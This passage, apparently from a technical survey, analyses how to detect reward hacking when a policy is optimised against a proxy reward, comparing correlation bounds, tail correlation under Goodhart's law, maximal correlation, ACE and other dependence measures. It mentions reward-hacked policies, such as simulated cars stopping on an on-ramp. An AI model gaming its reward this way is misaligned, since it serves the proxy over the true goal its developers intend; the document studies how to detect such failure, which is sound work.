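The theorem also does not guarantee that a developer can find a safe improvement. For any r strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. Their experiments did better than this worst case, but they chose the penalty's strength by looking at true reward, which a developer with few gold labels could not do.

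Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the definition further. They consider every true reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The worst case has an exact formula, which gives

$$\Delta Y \;\ge\; r\,\Delta X - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\Delta X)^2}.$$

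The robust bound is tighter than the first. At n = 16 in the three-output example, true quality is 0.079 above the reference level. The first bound guarantees a gain of 0.074, and the robust one guarantees the full 0.079. But setting each bound to zero gives the same condition, $(\Delta X)^2 = (1-r^2)\chi^2$, so both rule out reward hacking over the same range.

Both results also depend on what the reference policy does. The correlation places no constraint on the true reward in situations the reference policy never reaches, so the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad. A language model gives almost every output some tiny probability, but the bound can still be too weak to be useful. Suppose optimisation raises the share of one kind of output from one in a million to one in ten. Then √χ² is at least 100, and with r = 0.9 the proxy reward would have to rise by 44 standard deviations before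 the bound became useful. The cars that stop permanently on the on-ramp are an example of this problem, since human drivers hardly ever do that.

In practice, r is also hard to determine. Liu, Sun and Zheng chose it by grid search rather than measuring the correlation, with values ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose.

### Correlation among the top scores

An optimiser cares mostly about outputs with high proxy rewards, while an ordinary correlation gives most of its weight to the rest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, therefore study the correlation within the top fraction α of proxy scores:

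$$\rho_\alpha = \mathrm{Corr}(X, Y \mid X \ge x_\alpha), \qquad P(X \ge x_\alpha) = \alpha.$$

A smaller α means stricter selection, roughly like best-of-n with n = 1/α. If $\rho_\alpha$ is near zero at the top, further selection doesn't improve true quality, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, $\rho_\alpha$ is negative and further selection lowers true quality.

This statistic looks ahead, whereas the whole-run correlation looks back. The covariance within the top fraction can be written as

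$$\mathrm{Cov}_\alpha(X,Y) = \int_{x_\alpha}^{\infty} P(X \ge x \mid X \ge x_\alpha)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X \ge x] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X \ge x_\alpha]\Big)\,dx.$$

The bracket is the change in mean true quality when the threshold rises from $x_\alpha$ to $x$. The covariance adds up these changes over all higher thresholds, giving more weight to thresholds that more outputs pass. If mean true quality rises to a single peak and then falls as the threshold rises, every bracket is negative at the peak, so the covariance must turn negative before the peak.

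What happens at the top depends on the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the proxy as X = Y + Z, with the error Z independent of true quality Y, and work through several distributions:

| True quality | Error | Correlation within the top fraction | Mean quality of the selected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Shrinks slowly towards zero | Keeps rising |
| Uniform | Exponential | Exactly zero beyond some point | Levels off |
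| Uniform | Power law | Turns negative, then returns to zero | Rises, then falls to the reference average |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law, much thicker tail | Eventually turns negative | Eventually falls |

In the Gaussian case, an overall correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.65 among the top 10% of proxy scores, 0.54 among the top 1% and 0.43 among the top 0.01%, even though true quality rises throughout. The correlation falls because the selected proxy scores are close together while the errors are still spread out. A developer who stopped optimising whenever the correlation weakened would therefore stop while true quality was still improving.

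With power-law errors, by contrast, an error known to exceed some large value has an expected excess proportional to that value. A poor output needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, so it tends to pass by a wider margin. Among the selected outputs, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores.

As a rule of thumb, El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise against selecting a fraction smaller than ε, the standard deviation of the error divided by that of true quality. They base this on the case with uniform quality and power-law errors. In terms of the overall correlation ρ, $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$. By their figures, the strictest advisable selection is the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14%, or about best-of-7, at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

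These numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because the rule ignores constant factors. If true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are small and follow a power law, mean quality peaks when the selected fraction equals the error's standard deviation, ε/√12 or about 0.29ε. That would turn 49% into 14% and 14% into 4%. The assumptions matter much more than the constants. With Gaussian errors, no limit is needed. When true quality also follows a power law, harm can begin far later. In one of their examples, ε is 1/256, but the strong form appears only when selection reaches about one output in four million.

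If the error Z is independent of true quality Y, a better output is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, so selection cannot push mean quality below the reference average. True quality can still fall from its peak, but reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it cannot happen.

This floor disappears when the error depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every quality level, but a thicker tail for worse outputs. As selection gets stricter, expected quality falls without limit. They also simulated a recommender system whose proxy underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape what the user asks for. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the candidate with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the true goal, while the best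 candidate scored 56,539.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the theory to dependent errors. They first consider quality and error that are jointly Gaussian with any covariance. If quality has the larger variance, the correlation within the top fraction still falls to zero while expected quality grows without limit, an outcome they call benign. The growth rate is the regression slope of quality on the proxy. So in the jointly Gaussian case, the sign of the overall Pearson correlation is enough to show whether true quality rises or falls at every strength of selection.

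Their other case combines exponentially distributed quality with power-law errors that tend to be largest when quality is lowest. As selection becomes stricter, expected quality falls to zero, its minimum, even though the overall correlation can be close to 1 if the errors are small enough in scale. Majka and El-Mhamdi report that quality falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, the reverse of what one would expect. This difference appears when selection is measured by the proxy threshold, but disappears when it is measured by the fraction selected, α. Under strict selection, expected quality is then approximately α for any of these tails, compared with an average of 1 before selection.

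*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from these results that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because it depends on the tail of an error that nobody can specify. Maier, Maier and David regard the strong form as a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Their argument is convincing for extremes that no one has sampled, but the theorems cover only particular distributions and don't show how common the strong form is.

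A developer could also measure part of the tail by drawing 10,000 outputs from the reference policy, obtaining gold labels for the 100 with the highest proxy rewards, and estimating the correlation within that top 1%. The margin of error would be about 0.2 if the true correlation is near zero. This estimate would not cover stricter selection, or outputs that the reference policy almost never produces but reinforcement learning makes common. Estimating the correlation for those outputs requires pairs of proxy and gold rewards from the current policy.

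## What does maximal correlation catch, and what does it lose?

Maximal correlation transforms both variables before correlating them, so it can capture nonlinear relations that Pearson's correlation misses. With unlimited data, it detects any dependence between proxy reward and true quality. However, the transformations hide whether quality rises or falls as the reward increases, so the value alone cannot reveal over-optimisation.

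### Definition and axioms

The maximal correlation of X and Y is

$$S(X,Y) = \sup_{f,\,g}\; \rho\big(f(X),\, g(Y)\big),$$

where ρ is the Pearson correlation and f and g range over all functions that give f(X) and g(Y) finite, positive variances. The functions need not be increasing or even continuous. For $Y = X^2$, choosing $f(x) = x^2$ and $g(y) = y$ gives a correlation of 1. The definition uses a supremum (the smallest number that no correlation exceeds) because sometimes the correlations come arbitrarily close to S without any pair of functions reaching it.

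The idea began with tables of categories. H. O. Hirschfeld, in *A Connection between Correlation and Contingency* (1935), took a table of joint probabilities and looked for numerical values to assign to its rows and columns. Some assignment gives a nonzero correlation unless the row and column variables are independent. Hans Gebelein gave the quantity its name in 1941. The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi (1959), in *On Measures of Dependence*, then proposed seven axioms for a measure of dependence:

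- It exists for every pair of variables, provided neither is constant.
- It is symmetric, so swapping X and Y changes nothing.
- It lies between 0 and 1.
- It is 0 exactly when the variables are independent.
- It is 1 if either variable is a function of the other.
- One-to-one transformations of either variable leave it unchanged.
- If the variables are jointly Gaussian, it equals the absolute value of Pearson's correlation.

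Maximal correlation satisfies all seven. The absolute value of Pearson's correlation satisfies only the axioms on symmetry, range and Gaussian variables.

The axiom about independence matters most for detection. To prove it, let f(X) be 1 when X is below a threshold a and 0 otherwise, and define g(Y) similarly with a threshold b. The covariance of f(X) and g(Y) is then $P(X<a,\,Y<b) - P(X<a)\,P(Y<b)$. If X and Y are dependent, this is nonzero for some a and b. Reversing the sign of f if necessary makes the correlation positive, so S is positive too.

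Maximal correlation is not the only measure that satisfies all seven axioms. Rényi noted that one based on mutual information, the amount of information each variable carries about the other, does too.

### The correlation ratio

A simpler measure transforms only one of the variables. The correlation ratio of true quality on the proxy is

$$\eta(Y \mid X) = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}}.$$

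The numerator is the variance of the average true quality at each proxy score, so the squared ratio is the share of the variance in quality that the average-quality curve explains. The ratio is also the highest Pearson correlation between Y and any function of X, and the average-quality curve is the function that reaches it. Since Pearson's correlation transforms neither variable and maximal correlation transforms both,

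$$|\rho(X,Y)| \;\le\; \eta(Y \mid X) \;\le\; S(X,Y).$$

The correlation ratio can be zero for dependent variables. Suppose the points (X, Y) are spread uniformly over a disc centred on zero. The average of Y is zero at every value of X, and vice versa, so the correlation ratio is zero in both directions. But Y varies less near the left and right edges of the disc, and maximal correlation detects this. It equals 1/3, the correlation between $f(X) = -X^2$ and $g(Y) = Y^2$.

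Domanovitz and Erez (2019) say in *On the Importance of Asymmetry and Monotonicity Constraints in Maximal Correlation Analysis* that the correlation ratio equals zero too easily and maximal correlation equals one too easily. The first flaw does little harm when detecting over-optimisation, which is a fall in average quality. The correlation ratio misses changes in the spread of quality, but when it is zero, average quality is the same at every proxy score, so best-of-n leaves average quality unchanged however large n is.

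### A three-level example

Suppose a proxy gives low, middle and high scores equally often, and a gold label marks each answer as good or bad. The probability of a good answer is 0.2 at a low score, 0.8 at a middle score and 0.2 at a high score. If the scores are 1, 2 and 3, Pearson's correlation is zero, because the rise from low to middle cancels the fall from middle to high.

For variables with finitely many values, maximal correlation comes from a matrix calculation that Huang and Xu (2019), in *On the Sample Complexity of HGR Maximal Correlation Functions for Large* *Datasets*, set out. The matrix has one row for each value of Y and one column for each value of X, with entries

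$$\tilde B(y,x) = \frac{P(x,y) - P(x)P(y)}{\sqrt{P(x)P(y)}}.$$

Each entry compares the actual probability of a combination with its probability under independence. Let $u(x) = f(x)\sqrt{P(x)}$ and $v(y) = g(y)\sqrt{P(y)}$. If f(X) and g(Y) have mean zero and variance one, then u and v are unit vectors, and the correlation of f(X) and g(Y) is $v^{\mathsf T}\tilde B u$. The largest value of this product over all unit vectors is the matrix's largest singular value. Standard numerical software can compute a singular value decomposition, which returns this value and the u and v that attain it. Dividing their entries by $\sqrt{P(x)}$ and $\sqrt{P(y)}$ recovers the transformations f and g.

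In the example, 40% of all answers are good, and the calculation gives:

| Proxy score | Probability of a good answer | Matrix entry, good | Matrix entry, bad | Transformed score f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | −0.18 | 0.15 | −0.71 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.37 | −0.30 | 1.41 |
| High | 0.2 | −0.18 | 0.15 | −0.71 |

The entries for bad answers are a fixed multiple of those for good answers, so the matrix has only one nonzero singular value. The square of that value equals the sum of the squared entries, 1/3, so the maximal correlation is $\sqrt{1/3}$, or about 0.58. The transformation f puts the middle score above the other two, which turns the hump into a rising relation that Pearson's correlation can measure. The function g assigns 1.22 to good answers and −0.82 to bad ones.

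The correlation ratio gives the same result with less work. Average quality is 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, so its variance around the overall mean of 0.4 is 0.08. The variance of the labels is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the square root of 0.08/0.24 is again 0.58. The correlation ratio and maximal correlation always agree when quality is binary. A function of a binary variable takes at most two values, so it only shifts and rescales the variable, which can change the sign of Pearson's correlation but not its size. Only the transformation of X therefore matters, not that of Y.

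When the labels are good-or-bad and the scores are grouped into bands, the squared maximal correlation multiplied by the number of labelled examples is Pearson's chi-squared statistic for the table of counts.

### The ACE algorithm

With continuous scores or many categories, a developer rarely has enough data to estimate the whole matrix. The usual alternative is the alternating conditional expectations (ACE) algorithm, which Breiman and Friedman (1982), in *Estimating Optimal Transformations for Multiple Regression and Correlation*, introduced for regression. With one proxy, it works as follows:

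1. Start with g(Y) equal to Y, shifted and rescaled to have mean zero and variance one.
2. Set f(x) to the average of g(Y) among outputs with proxy score x.
3. Set g(y) to the average of f(X) among outputs with quality y, and rescale g to variance one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the mean squared difference between g(Y) and f(X) stops falling.

Steps 2 and 3 each choose the best function for one variable while holding the other function fixed, so the squared difference never rises. When the algorithm reaches the best pair, the squared difference equals 1 − S², and the standard deviation of f(X) equals S.

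In the three-level example, step 1 assigns 1.22 to good answers and −0.82 to bad ones. Step 2 assigns the three scores the values −0.41, 0.82 and −0.41, which have a standard deviation of 0.58. Step 3 returns the original values of g, so ACE stops after one pass, as it always does when quality is binary. In general, ACE is equivalent to the power method, which finds a matrix's largest singular value by repeated multiplication, so it converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close.

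The starting point can also matter. Suppose the developer reverses the roles and starts from the proxy score. Good and bad answers in the example both have an average score of exactly 2, so the first averaging step returns zero for both and leaves the algorithm nothing to rescale. Breiman and Friedman prove convergence only if the starting function has some overlap with the best one. Random variation in a real sample would usually provide a little overlap, but starting from true quality is safer when the relation might be hump-shaped.

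For a sample, the averages in steps 2 and 3 become estimates. If a variable is categorical, ACE averages the observations in each category. If it is continuous, ACE averages over nearby scores, which Breiman and Friedman did using local straight-line fits whose width adapted to the data. They ran the algorithm more than a thousand times on a variety of datasets, and it failed to converge in only one case, which was very contrived.

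### The missing sign

Maximal correlation is never negative, because reversing the sign of f turns any negative correlation into a positive one. On the noiseless checkpoint curve from the previous section, it is 1 before, at and after the peak, because the proxy determines true quality throughout.

Rearranging the probabilities in the three-level example shows how much information this loses. In the table below, g gives good answers the higher value, and the last column compares ordinary outputs with the winners of best-of-5:

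| Probability of a good answer at low, middle and high scores | Pearson | Maximal correlation | Transformed scores f | Share of good answers, from n = 1 to n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | −0.71, −0.71, 1.41 | 40% to 72% |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 0.58 | −0.71, 1.41, −0.71 | 40% to 28% |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.50 | 0.58 | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 | 40% to 20% |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.71, −1.41, 0.71 | 60% to 72% |

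Selecting for high scores helps in the first and last rows and hurts in the middle two, but maximal correlation is the same in all four. Pearson's correlation distinguishes the first three rows but is zero for both the hump and the valley.

Maximal correlation ignores the order of the proxy scores because it satisfies the axiom that one-to-one transformations leave a dependence measure unchanged. Swapping the labels "middle" and "high" is such a transformation, so maximal correlation has the same value whether the best answers have middle scores or high ones. This matters because optimisation pushes towards high scores. Any other measure that satisfies the axiom has the same limitation.

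Tjøstheim and colleagues discuss changing the axioms so that the measure ranges from −1 to 1 and equals Pearson's correlation, including its sign, for Gaussian variables. A sign would help when quality only rises or only falls as the proxy reward increases. But a noiseless, symmetric hump would have to receive either 1 or −1, because the proxy reward determines quality, and neither value describes a relation that rises and then falls.

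A related problem is that maximal correlation is symmetric. It gives one number for both directions, but a developer wants to know how well the score predicts quality. In the original three-level example, the correlation ratio is 0.58 for quality on score but zero for score on quality, because good and bad answers have the same average score. Domanovitz and Erez argue that a measure of predictability need not be symmetric, and replace the symmetry axiom with one that allows the two directions to differ.

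### Equalling one too easily

Maximal correlation can also be 1 when the score is almost useless for predicting quality. Domanovitz and Erez illustrate this with two random whole numbers that share only their last binary digit:

$$X = C + \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i 2^i, \qquad Y = C + \sum_{i=1}^{N} B_i 2^i.$$

Here C and all the $A_i$ and $B_i$ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so X and Y are both odd or both even, and otherwise unrelated. If f and g give 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, f(X) always equals g(Y), so maximal correlation is 1.

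Suppose N = 9, so that the proxy score and quality both run from 0 to 1,023. If the score is odd, quality is odd too, but knowing this barely helps to predict whether quality is near 0 or near 1,023. The correlation ratio is therefore only 0.0017.

Rényi knew that maximal correlation could equal 1 without either variable determining the other. He considered an axiom to rule this out but found it too restrictive, and he advised using other measures, such as the correlation ratio, alongside maximal correlation. One of his examples shows that an arbitrarily small share of the data can make maximal correlation equal 1. Points (x, y) are spread uniformly over a region whose two boundary curves meet at the origin, where both are tangent to the line y = x. If f(x) is 1 when x is between 0 and a small number ε, and 0 otherwise, and g(y) is defined the same way, their correlation approaches 1 as ε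 shrinks, even though fewer and fewer points fall in that range.

A better estimator cannot remove the problem, because it lies in the definition. *Four simple axioms of dependence measures* proves that a measure cannot be continuous if it is defined for all bounded, nonconstant variables and is invariant under all one-to-one transformations, and concludes that applying maximal correlation is therefore problematic. In the shared-digit example, if both numbers are divided by $2^N$, their joint distribution approaches that of two independent variables as N grows. Maximal correlation is 1 for every finite N but jumps to 0 for the limiting distribution.

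Allowing only increasing transformations of both variables would rule out the odd-and-even trick, but it would also stop f from rising and then falling as the proxy increases. Domanovitz and Erez restrict only g, the transformation of the response, which here is true quality. They quote the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, who argued that predicting the response requires a reversible transformation of it, whereas the predictor's transformation can take whatever shape fits the data. Leo Breiman, one of ACE's inventors, disagreed with routine restrictions because an unexpected change of direction can lead to a discovery. The change that matters to a developer is in how quality depends on the proxy, and restricting only g leaves that visible.

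Requiring g to be increasing is still too weak if g can be flat over a long stretch. Suppose true quality is uniform between −10 and 10. The proxy equals quality when quality exceeds 9 and is otherwise random noise between −1 and 1. A g that is flat below 9 and rises above it gives a correlation of 1, even though the proxy cannot rank the 95% of outputs whose quality is 9 or lower.

Domanovitz and Erez therefore also limit how steep or flat g can be. For any two quality levels $y_1 < y_2$, they require

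$$\kappa\,(y_2-y_1) \;\le\; g(y_2)-g(y_1) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\,(y_2-y_1),$$

with κ strictly between 0 and 1, and leave f unrestricted. For continuous or discrete distributions, the resulting measure is 0 only under independence and 1 only when the proxy determines quality. At κ = 1, it becomes the correlation ratio.

The restriction makes a value of exactly 1 meaningful, but values just below 1 can still be misleading. In the example with 95% noise, κ = 0.1 lowers the measure only to about 0.96, while the correlation ratio is 0.38. Domanovitz and Erez know of no efficient way to compute the measure for κ between 0 and 1, and approximate it with a modified ACE algorithm.

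If the scale of true quality has a clear meaning, such as the share of correct answers, using the correlation ratio avoids having to choose κ. The problem does not arise with binary gold labels, because maximal correlation then equals the correlation ratio and is 1 only if the proxy determines the label.

A similar problem arises when a developer combines several proxies. In a simulation by Domanovitz and Erez, the response Y was uniform between 0 and 1. One predictor tracked only Y's position within each fifth of that range, while a noisier one tracked Y³. ACE gave almost no weight to the second predictor, although it was the better guide to Y. When the researchers allowed only increasing transformations of Y, the algorithm relied on the second predictor instead.

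### Small samples

Without smoothing or grouping, the sample maximal correlation is useless for continuous scores. If every output has a different proxy reward, some function f maps each reward to the quality observed with it, so the sample value is 1 whatever the true relation. Likewise, nine checkpoints with nine different mean rewards always give a sample value of 1, unless their quality measurements are all equal.

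Karakasis and Saad (2026) warn in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* that a high correlation between transformed measurements shows that the transformations agree, but a rich enough class of transformations can produce that agreement artificially.

Grouping scores into bands reduces the overfitting but doesn't remove it. If binary quality is independent of the proxy, the average squared sample maximal correlation with k non-empty bands and m gold labels is (k − 1)/(m − 1). With 30 labels, the root-mean-square correlation is about 0.26 for three bands and 0.56 for ten. Ten bands would therefore make an unrelated proxy look almost as informative as the one in the three-level example. With 300 labels, the figure for ten bands falls to 0.17.

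Breiman and Friedman found much less overfitting in a favourable case. They generated 200 points from

$$Y = \exp\left(\sin X + \varepsilon/2\right),$$

with X uniform over one full wave of the sine and ε standard Gaussian noise. The best transformations are sin X and log Y, and the true maximal correlation is 0.8165. Over 100 such datasets, ACE's estimates averaged 0.808 with a standard deviation of 0.031. Using the known best transformations gave an average of 0.814, so ACE did not inflate the result. But this relation is strong and smooth, and an estimator has more room to overfit when the true relation is weak. Garbett, in *acepack*, a software package that implements ACE, says that a related method called AVAS works better when the correlation is low.

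For variables with finitely many values, Huang and Xu derive how quickly the probability of a given learning error shrinks as the number of samples grows. Their results apply to large datasets and small errors, so they offer little guidance for a few dozen gold labels. Two of their findings are still useful here.

The first concerns the transformation f. Its error depends on the gap between the two largest singular values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. If $\phi$ is the true singular vector for X and $\hat\phi$ the estimated one, with matching signs, then

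$$\|\phi-\hat\phi\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}\left(\|\tilde B\phi\|^2-\|\tilde B\hat\phi\|^2\right).$$

The bracket measures how much dependence the estimated vector misses. When $\sigma_1 = 0.58$, the factor in front of the bracket is 6 if $\sigma_2$ is zero and 24 if $\sigma_2$ is 0.5. A sample can therefore estimate maximal correlation well but leave the shape of f uncertain. This problem doesn't arise when quality is binary, because the matrix then has only one nonzero singular value.

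Huang and Xu also show that unlabelled samples help, because they improve the estimate of how often each value of X occurs. This suits reward models, since proxy rewards are cheap and gold labels are expensive. Their theory can also be used to divide a fixed budget between labelled and unlabelled samples, given the cost of each.

ACE can also underestimate maximal correlation. Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2015) tested it on noisy curves of many shapes in *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence*. If Y is a function of X plus independent noise, that function is one of the transformations f over which maximal correlation is maximised, so squared maximal correlation must be at least R², the share of Y's variance that the function explains. ACE sometimes returned values below this minimum. Reshef and colleagues note that ACE is an approximation and that no known algorithm finds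 the best transformations in general. Smoothing is a plausible cause, since averaging over nearby scores flattens a sharp bend.

A low ACE value is therefore weak evidence that the proxy and true quality are unrelated, and in a small sample, a high value is weak evidence that they are related. Repeatedly shuffling the gold labels and recomputing the value shows how high it gets by chance, but this doesn't help with values that are too low.

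### Reading the transformation

Plotting the fitted function f against the score can show where quality falls as the score rises, which the coefficient alone cannot. If f slopes down at the top, the highest-scoring outputs are worse than those just below them. The developer must first fix the direction of g, because reversing the signs of both f and g leaves their correlation unchanged. For binary labels, g should give good answers the higher value. When quality is graded, the simplest choice is to leave Y untransformed, which makes f the average-quality curve of the correlation ratio. For the reference policy, this curve also determines how true quality changes under best-of-n.

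Breiman and Friedman found a reversal of this kind in data on house prices in 506 districts of Boston. An earlier analysis had assumed that prices changed in one direction as air pollution increased. ACE's transformation for pollution rose at low concentrations and fell at higher ones, which no monotone curve could have captured. Across all 13 predictors, the ACE transformations reduced the unexplained share of variance from 0.20 to 0.11. The reversal is visible only in the plotted curve, not in these variance figures. De Veaux (1989), in *Finding Transformations for Regression Using the ACE Algorithm*, likewise recommends studying the transformations to learn how the variables are related, and shows how to approximate them with familiar formulas.

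A fitted decline at the top of the curve may be only noise, so the curve's uncertainty should be estimated. Breiman and Friedman suggest rerunning ACE on random subsets of the data or on bootstrap samples, which are datasets drawn with replacement from the original. A developer could then count how often the decline reappears.

A small decline takes many labels to confirm. Suppose the probabilities of a good answer at low, middle and high scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7. Under best-of-n, the share of good answers peaks at 71% when n = 4 and then falls towards 70%. If we swap the last two probabilities, the share keeps rising towards 80%. Maximal correlation is 0.53 in both cases, but f falls at the top in the first and rises in the second. The developer would need about 150 gold labels in each of the middle and high bands to put the difference between them two standard errors from zero.

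## What do other general measures of dependence offer?

Maximal correlation can equal 1 for an almost useless proxy, and computing it requires estimating two unknown transformations. Statisticians have proposed other general measures that avoid one or both problems, but these also don't indicate whether true quality rises or falls with the proxy reward. Replacing every quality value Y with −Y makes the best outputs the worst and reverses the sign of Pearson's correlation, but it leaves every general measure below unchanged. These measures differ in which relations score highly, whether swapping the two variables changes the value, and how they behave in small samples.

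### Spearman's correlation as the benchmark

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. Rank the outputs from 1 to n by proxy reward, rank them again by true quality, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of output i. If there are no ties,

$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's correlation equals 1 if quality always rises with the proxy and −1 if it always falls. It stays the same under any increasing rescaling of either variable, and its use of ranks limits the influence of extreme values. When Tjøstheim and colleagues added three outliers to 500 Gaussian points, Pearson's correlation moved from −0.53 to −0.36, but Spearman's moved only from −0.52 to −0.49.

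Spearman's correlation needs no tuning and little more computation than sorting the data, but it is not a general measure of dependence because it can be zero when the variables are dependent. On the curve $t = p(1-p)$ with evenly spaced checkpoints, it is 1 at the peak, 0.70 when a quarter of the peak gain has been lost, and zero when all of it has been lost. It therefore reacts about as late as Pearson's correlation.

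### Distances and kernels

Distance correlation, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007) introduced in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, works with pairs of outputs. If outputs with very different proxy rewards also tend to have very different quality, the two variables are dependent. The calculation has three steps:

1. For every pair of outputs k and l, compute the distances $|X_k - X_l|$ and $|Y_k - Y_l|$, which gives one table of distances per variable.
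2. In each table, subtract the row mean and the column mean from every entry and add the overall mean. Call the results $A_{kl}$ and $B_{kl}$.
3. Compute
$$\mathrm{dCor}^2 = \frac{\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}B_{kl}}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}^2\,\sum_{k,l} B_{kl}^2}}.$$

The distance correlation is the square root of this ratio. If both variables have finite means, its population value is zero exactly when the variables are independent. In a sample, it is 1 only if the points lie on a straight line, so it is below 1 for a curved relationship even without noise.

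The distance correlation is 0.49 for the full inverted U, with p uniform between 0 and 1, and 0.98 for either the rising or the falling half alone. In the three-level example from the previous section, it is 0.51 when good answers are concentrated at either end of the proxy scale, and 0.32 for both the hump and the valley. Unlike maximal correlation, distance correlation is therefore lower when the relationship bends, but added noise could lower it just as much.

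The method depends on leaving the distances unsquared. If step 1 used squared distances, the centred entries would be $-2(X_k-\bar X)(X_l-\bar X)$ and the result would be the absolute value of Pearson's correlation, which is zero for a symmetric hump.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses similarities instead of distances. A function called a kernel assigns each pair of outputs a similarity, for example $k(x,x') = \exp(-(x-x')^2/s)$, the Gaussian kernel. With a second kernel l for quality, and with (X′, Y′) an independent copy of (X, Y),

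$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')\,l(Y,Y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]\,\mathbb{E}[l(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')\mid X]\;\mathbb{E}[l(Y,Y')\mid Y]\big].$$

HSIC with Gaussian kernels is zero only when the variables are independent. It has no fixed maximum, but *The Exact Equivalence of Distance and Kernel Methods for Hypothesis Testing* (2018) explains that it can be normalised in the same way as distance correlation.

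The resemblance between the two measures is exact. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that the squared distance covariance, the unnormalised form of distance correlation, is four times HSIC with the kernel

$$k(x,x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x-x_0| + |x'-x_0| - |x-x'|\big),$$

where $x_0$ is any fixed point. Distance correlation is thus one choice from a large family. Other kernels extend the method to text and graphs, and both measures can compare several proxies with true quality at once.

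This flexibility requires choosing the kernel and its width s. If the Gaussian kernel is very wide, normalised HSIC misses a symmetric hump because it approaches the square of Pearson's correlation, by a limit that Székely and colleagues derive. If the kernel is very narrow, each output resembles only itself, and the normalised sample value approaches 1 whatever the relation. A common compromise is to set s to the median squared distance between outputs, as Lopez-Paz, Hennig and Schölkopf (2013) did in *The Randomized Dependence Coefficient*.

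### Mutual information

Mutual information is the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

$$I(X,Y) = \iint \mu(x,y)\,\log\frac{\mu(x,y)}{\mu_X(x)\,\mu_Y(y)}\,dx\,dy.$$

Here μ is the joint density, and $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the densities of each variable alone. Mutual information is symmetric and is zero only when the variables are independent. For jointly Gaussian variables with correlation r, it equals $-\tfrac12\log(1-r^2)$, which is 0.14 for r = 0.5 and 0.83 for r = 0.9. Because r is squared, the value is the same for r and −r. In the three-level example, mutual information is 0.17 for all four arrangements of good and bad answers.

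Mutual information has no upper limit. It is infinite if quality is a noiseless, continuously varying function of the proxy, whether that function rises, falls or does both.

Estimating it from data is harder than writing down the formula. A developer could divide the scatter plot into bins and count points, but the answer depends on the bins. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, use nearest neighbours instead:

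1. Choose a small whole number k.
2. For each point, find the distance to its kth nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their differences in X and in Y.
3. Count the other points whose X value alone lies strictly within that distance. Call this $n_x$, and count $n_y$ in the same way.
4. With N points in total, compute
$$\hat I = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \big\langle \psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_y+1) \big\rangle,$$
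where the angle brackets denote an average over points and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large arguments.

When proxy reward and quality are strongly dependent, points with similar proxy rewards also have similar quality. Few points are then close in one variable but not in the other, so the counts are small and the estimate is large.

The method uses the same distance for all the counts so that errors in estimating the separate densities tend to cancel. A larger k makes the estimate steadier but increases its systematic error, which depends roughly on k/N. Kraskov and colleagues found in simulations that this error vanished for independent variables, but they had no proof that it always does.

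Strong dependence is harder to estimate, because the estimator assumes that the points around each point are spread evenly. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) illustrates how neighbourhoods differ between uniform and strongly correlated data. A noiseless inverted U is an extreme case, since all its points lie on a curve. The estimate also cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k), because each count is at least k − 1. With k = 3, this limit is 3.7 for 100 points and 6.0 for 1,000, even when the true value is infinite. A developer who compares mutual information between periods should therefore use the same number of gold labels for each.

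### Searching over grids

The maximal information coefficient (MIC) turns mutual information into a score between 0 and 1. Draw a grid over the scatter plot, treat the row and column of each point as two discrete variables, and compute their mutual information. Then divide by the logarithm of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, since the mutual information cannot exceed this. MIC is the largest value that any permitted grid achieves:

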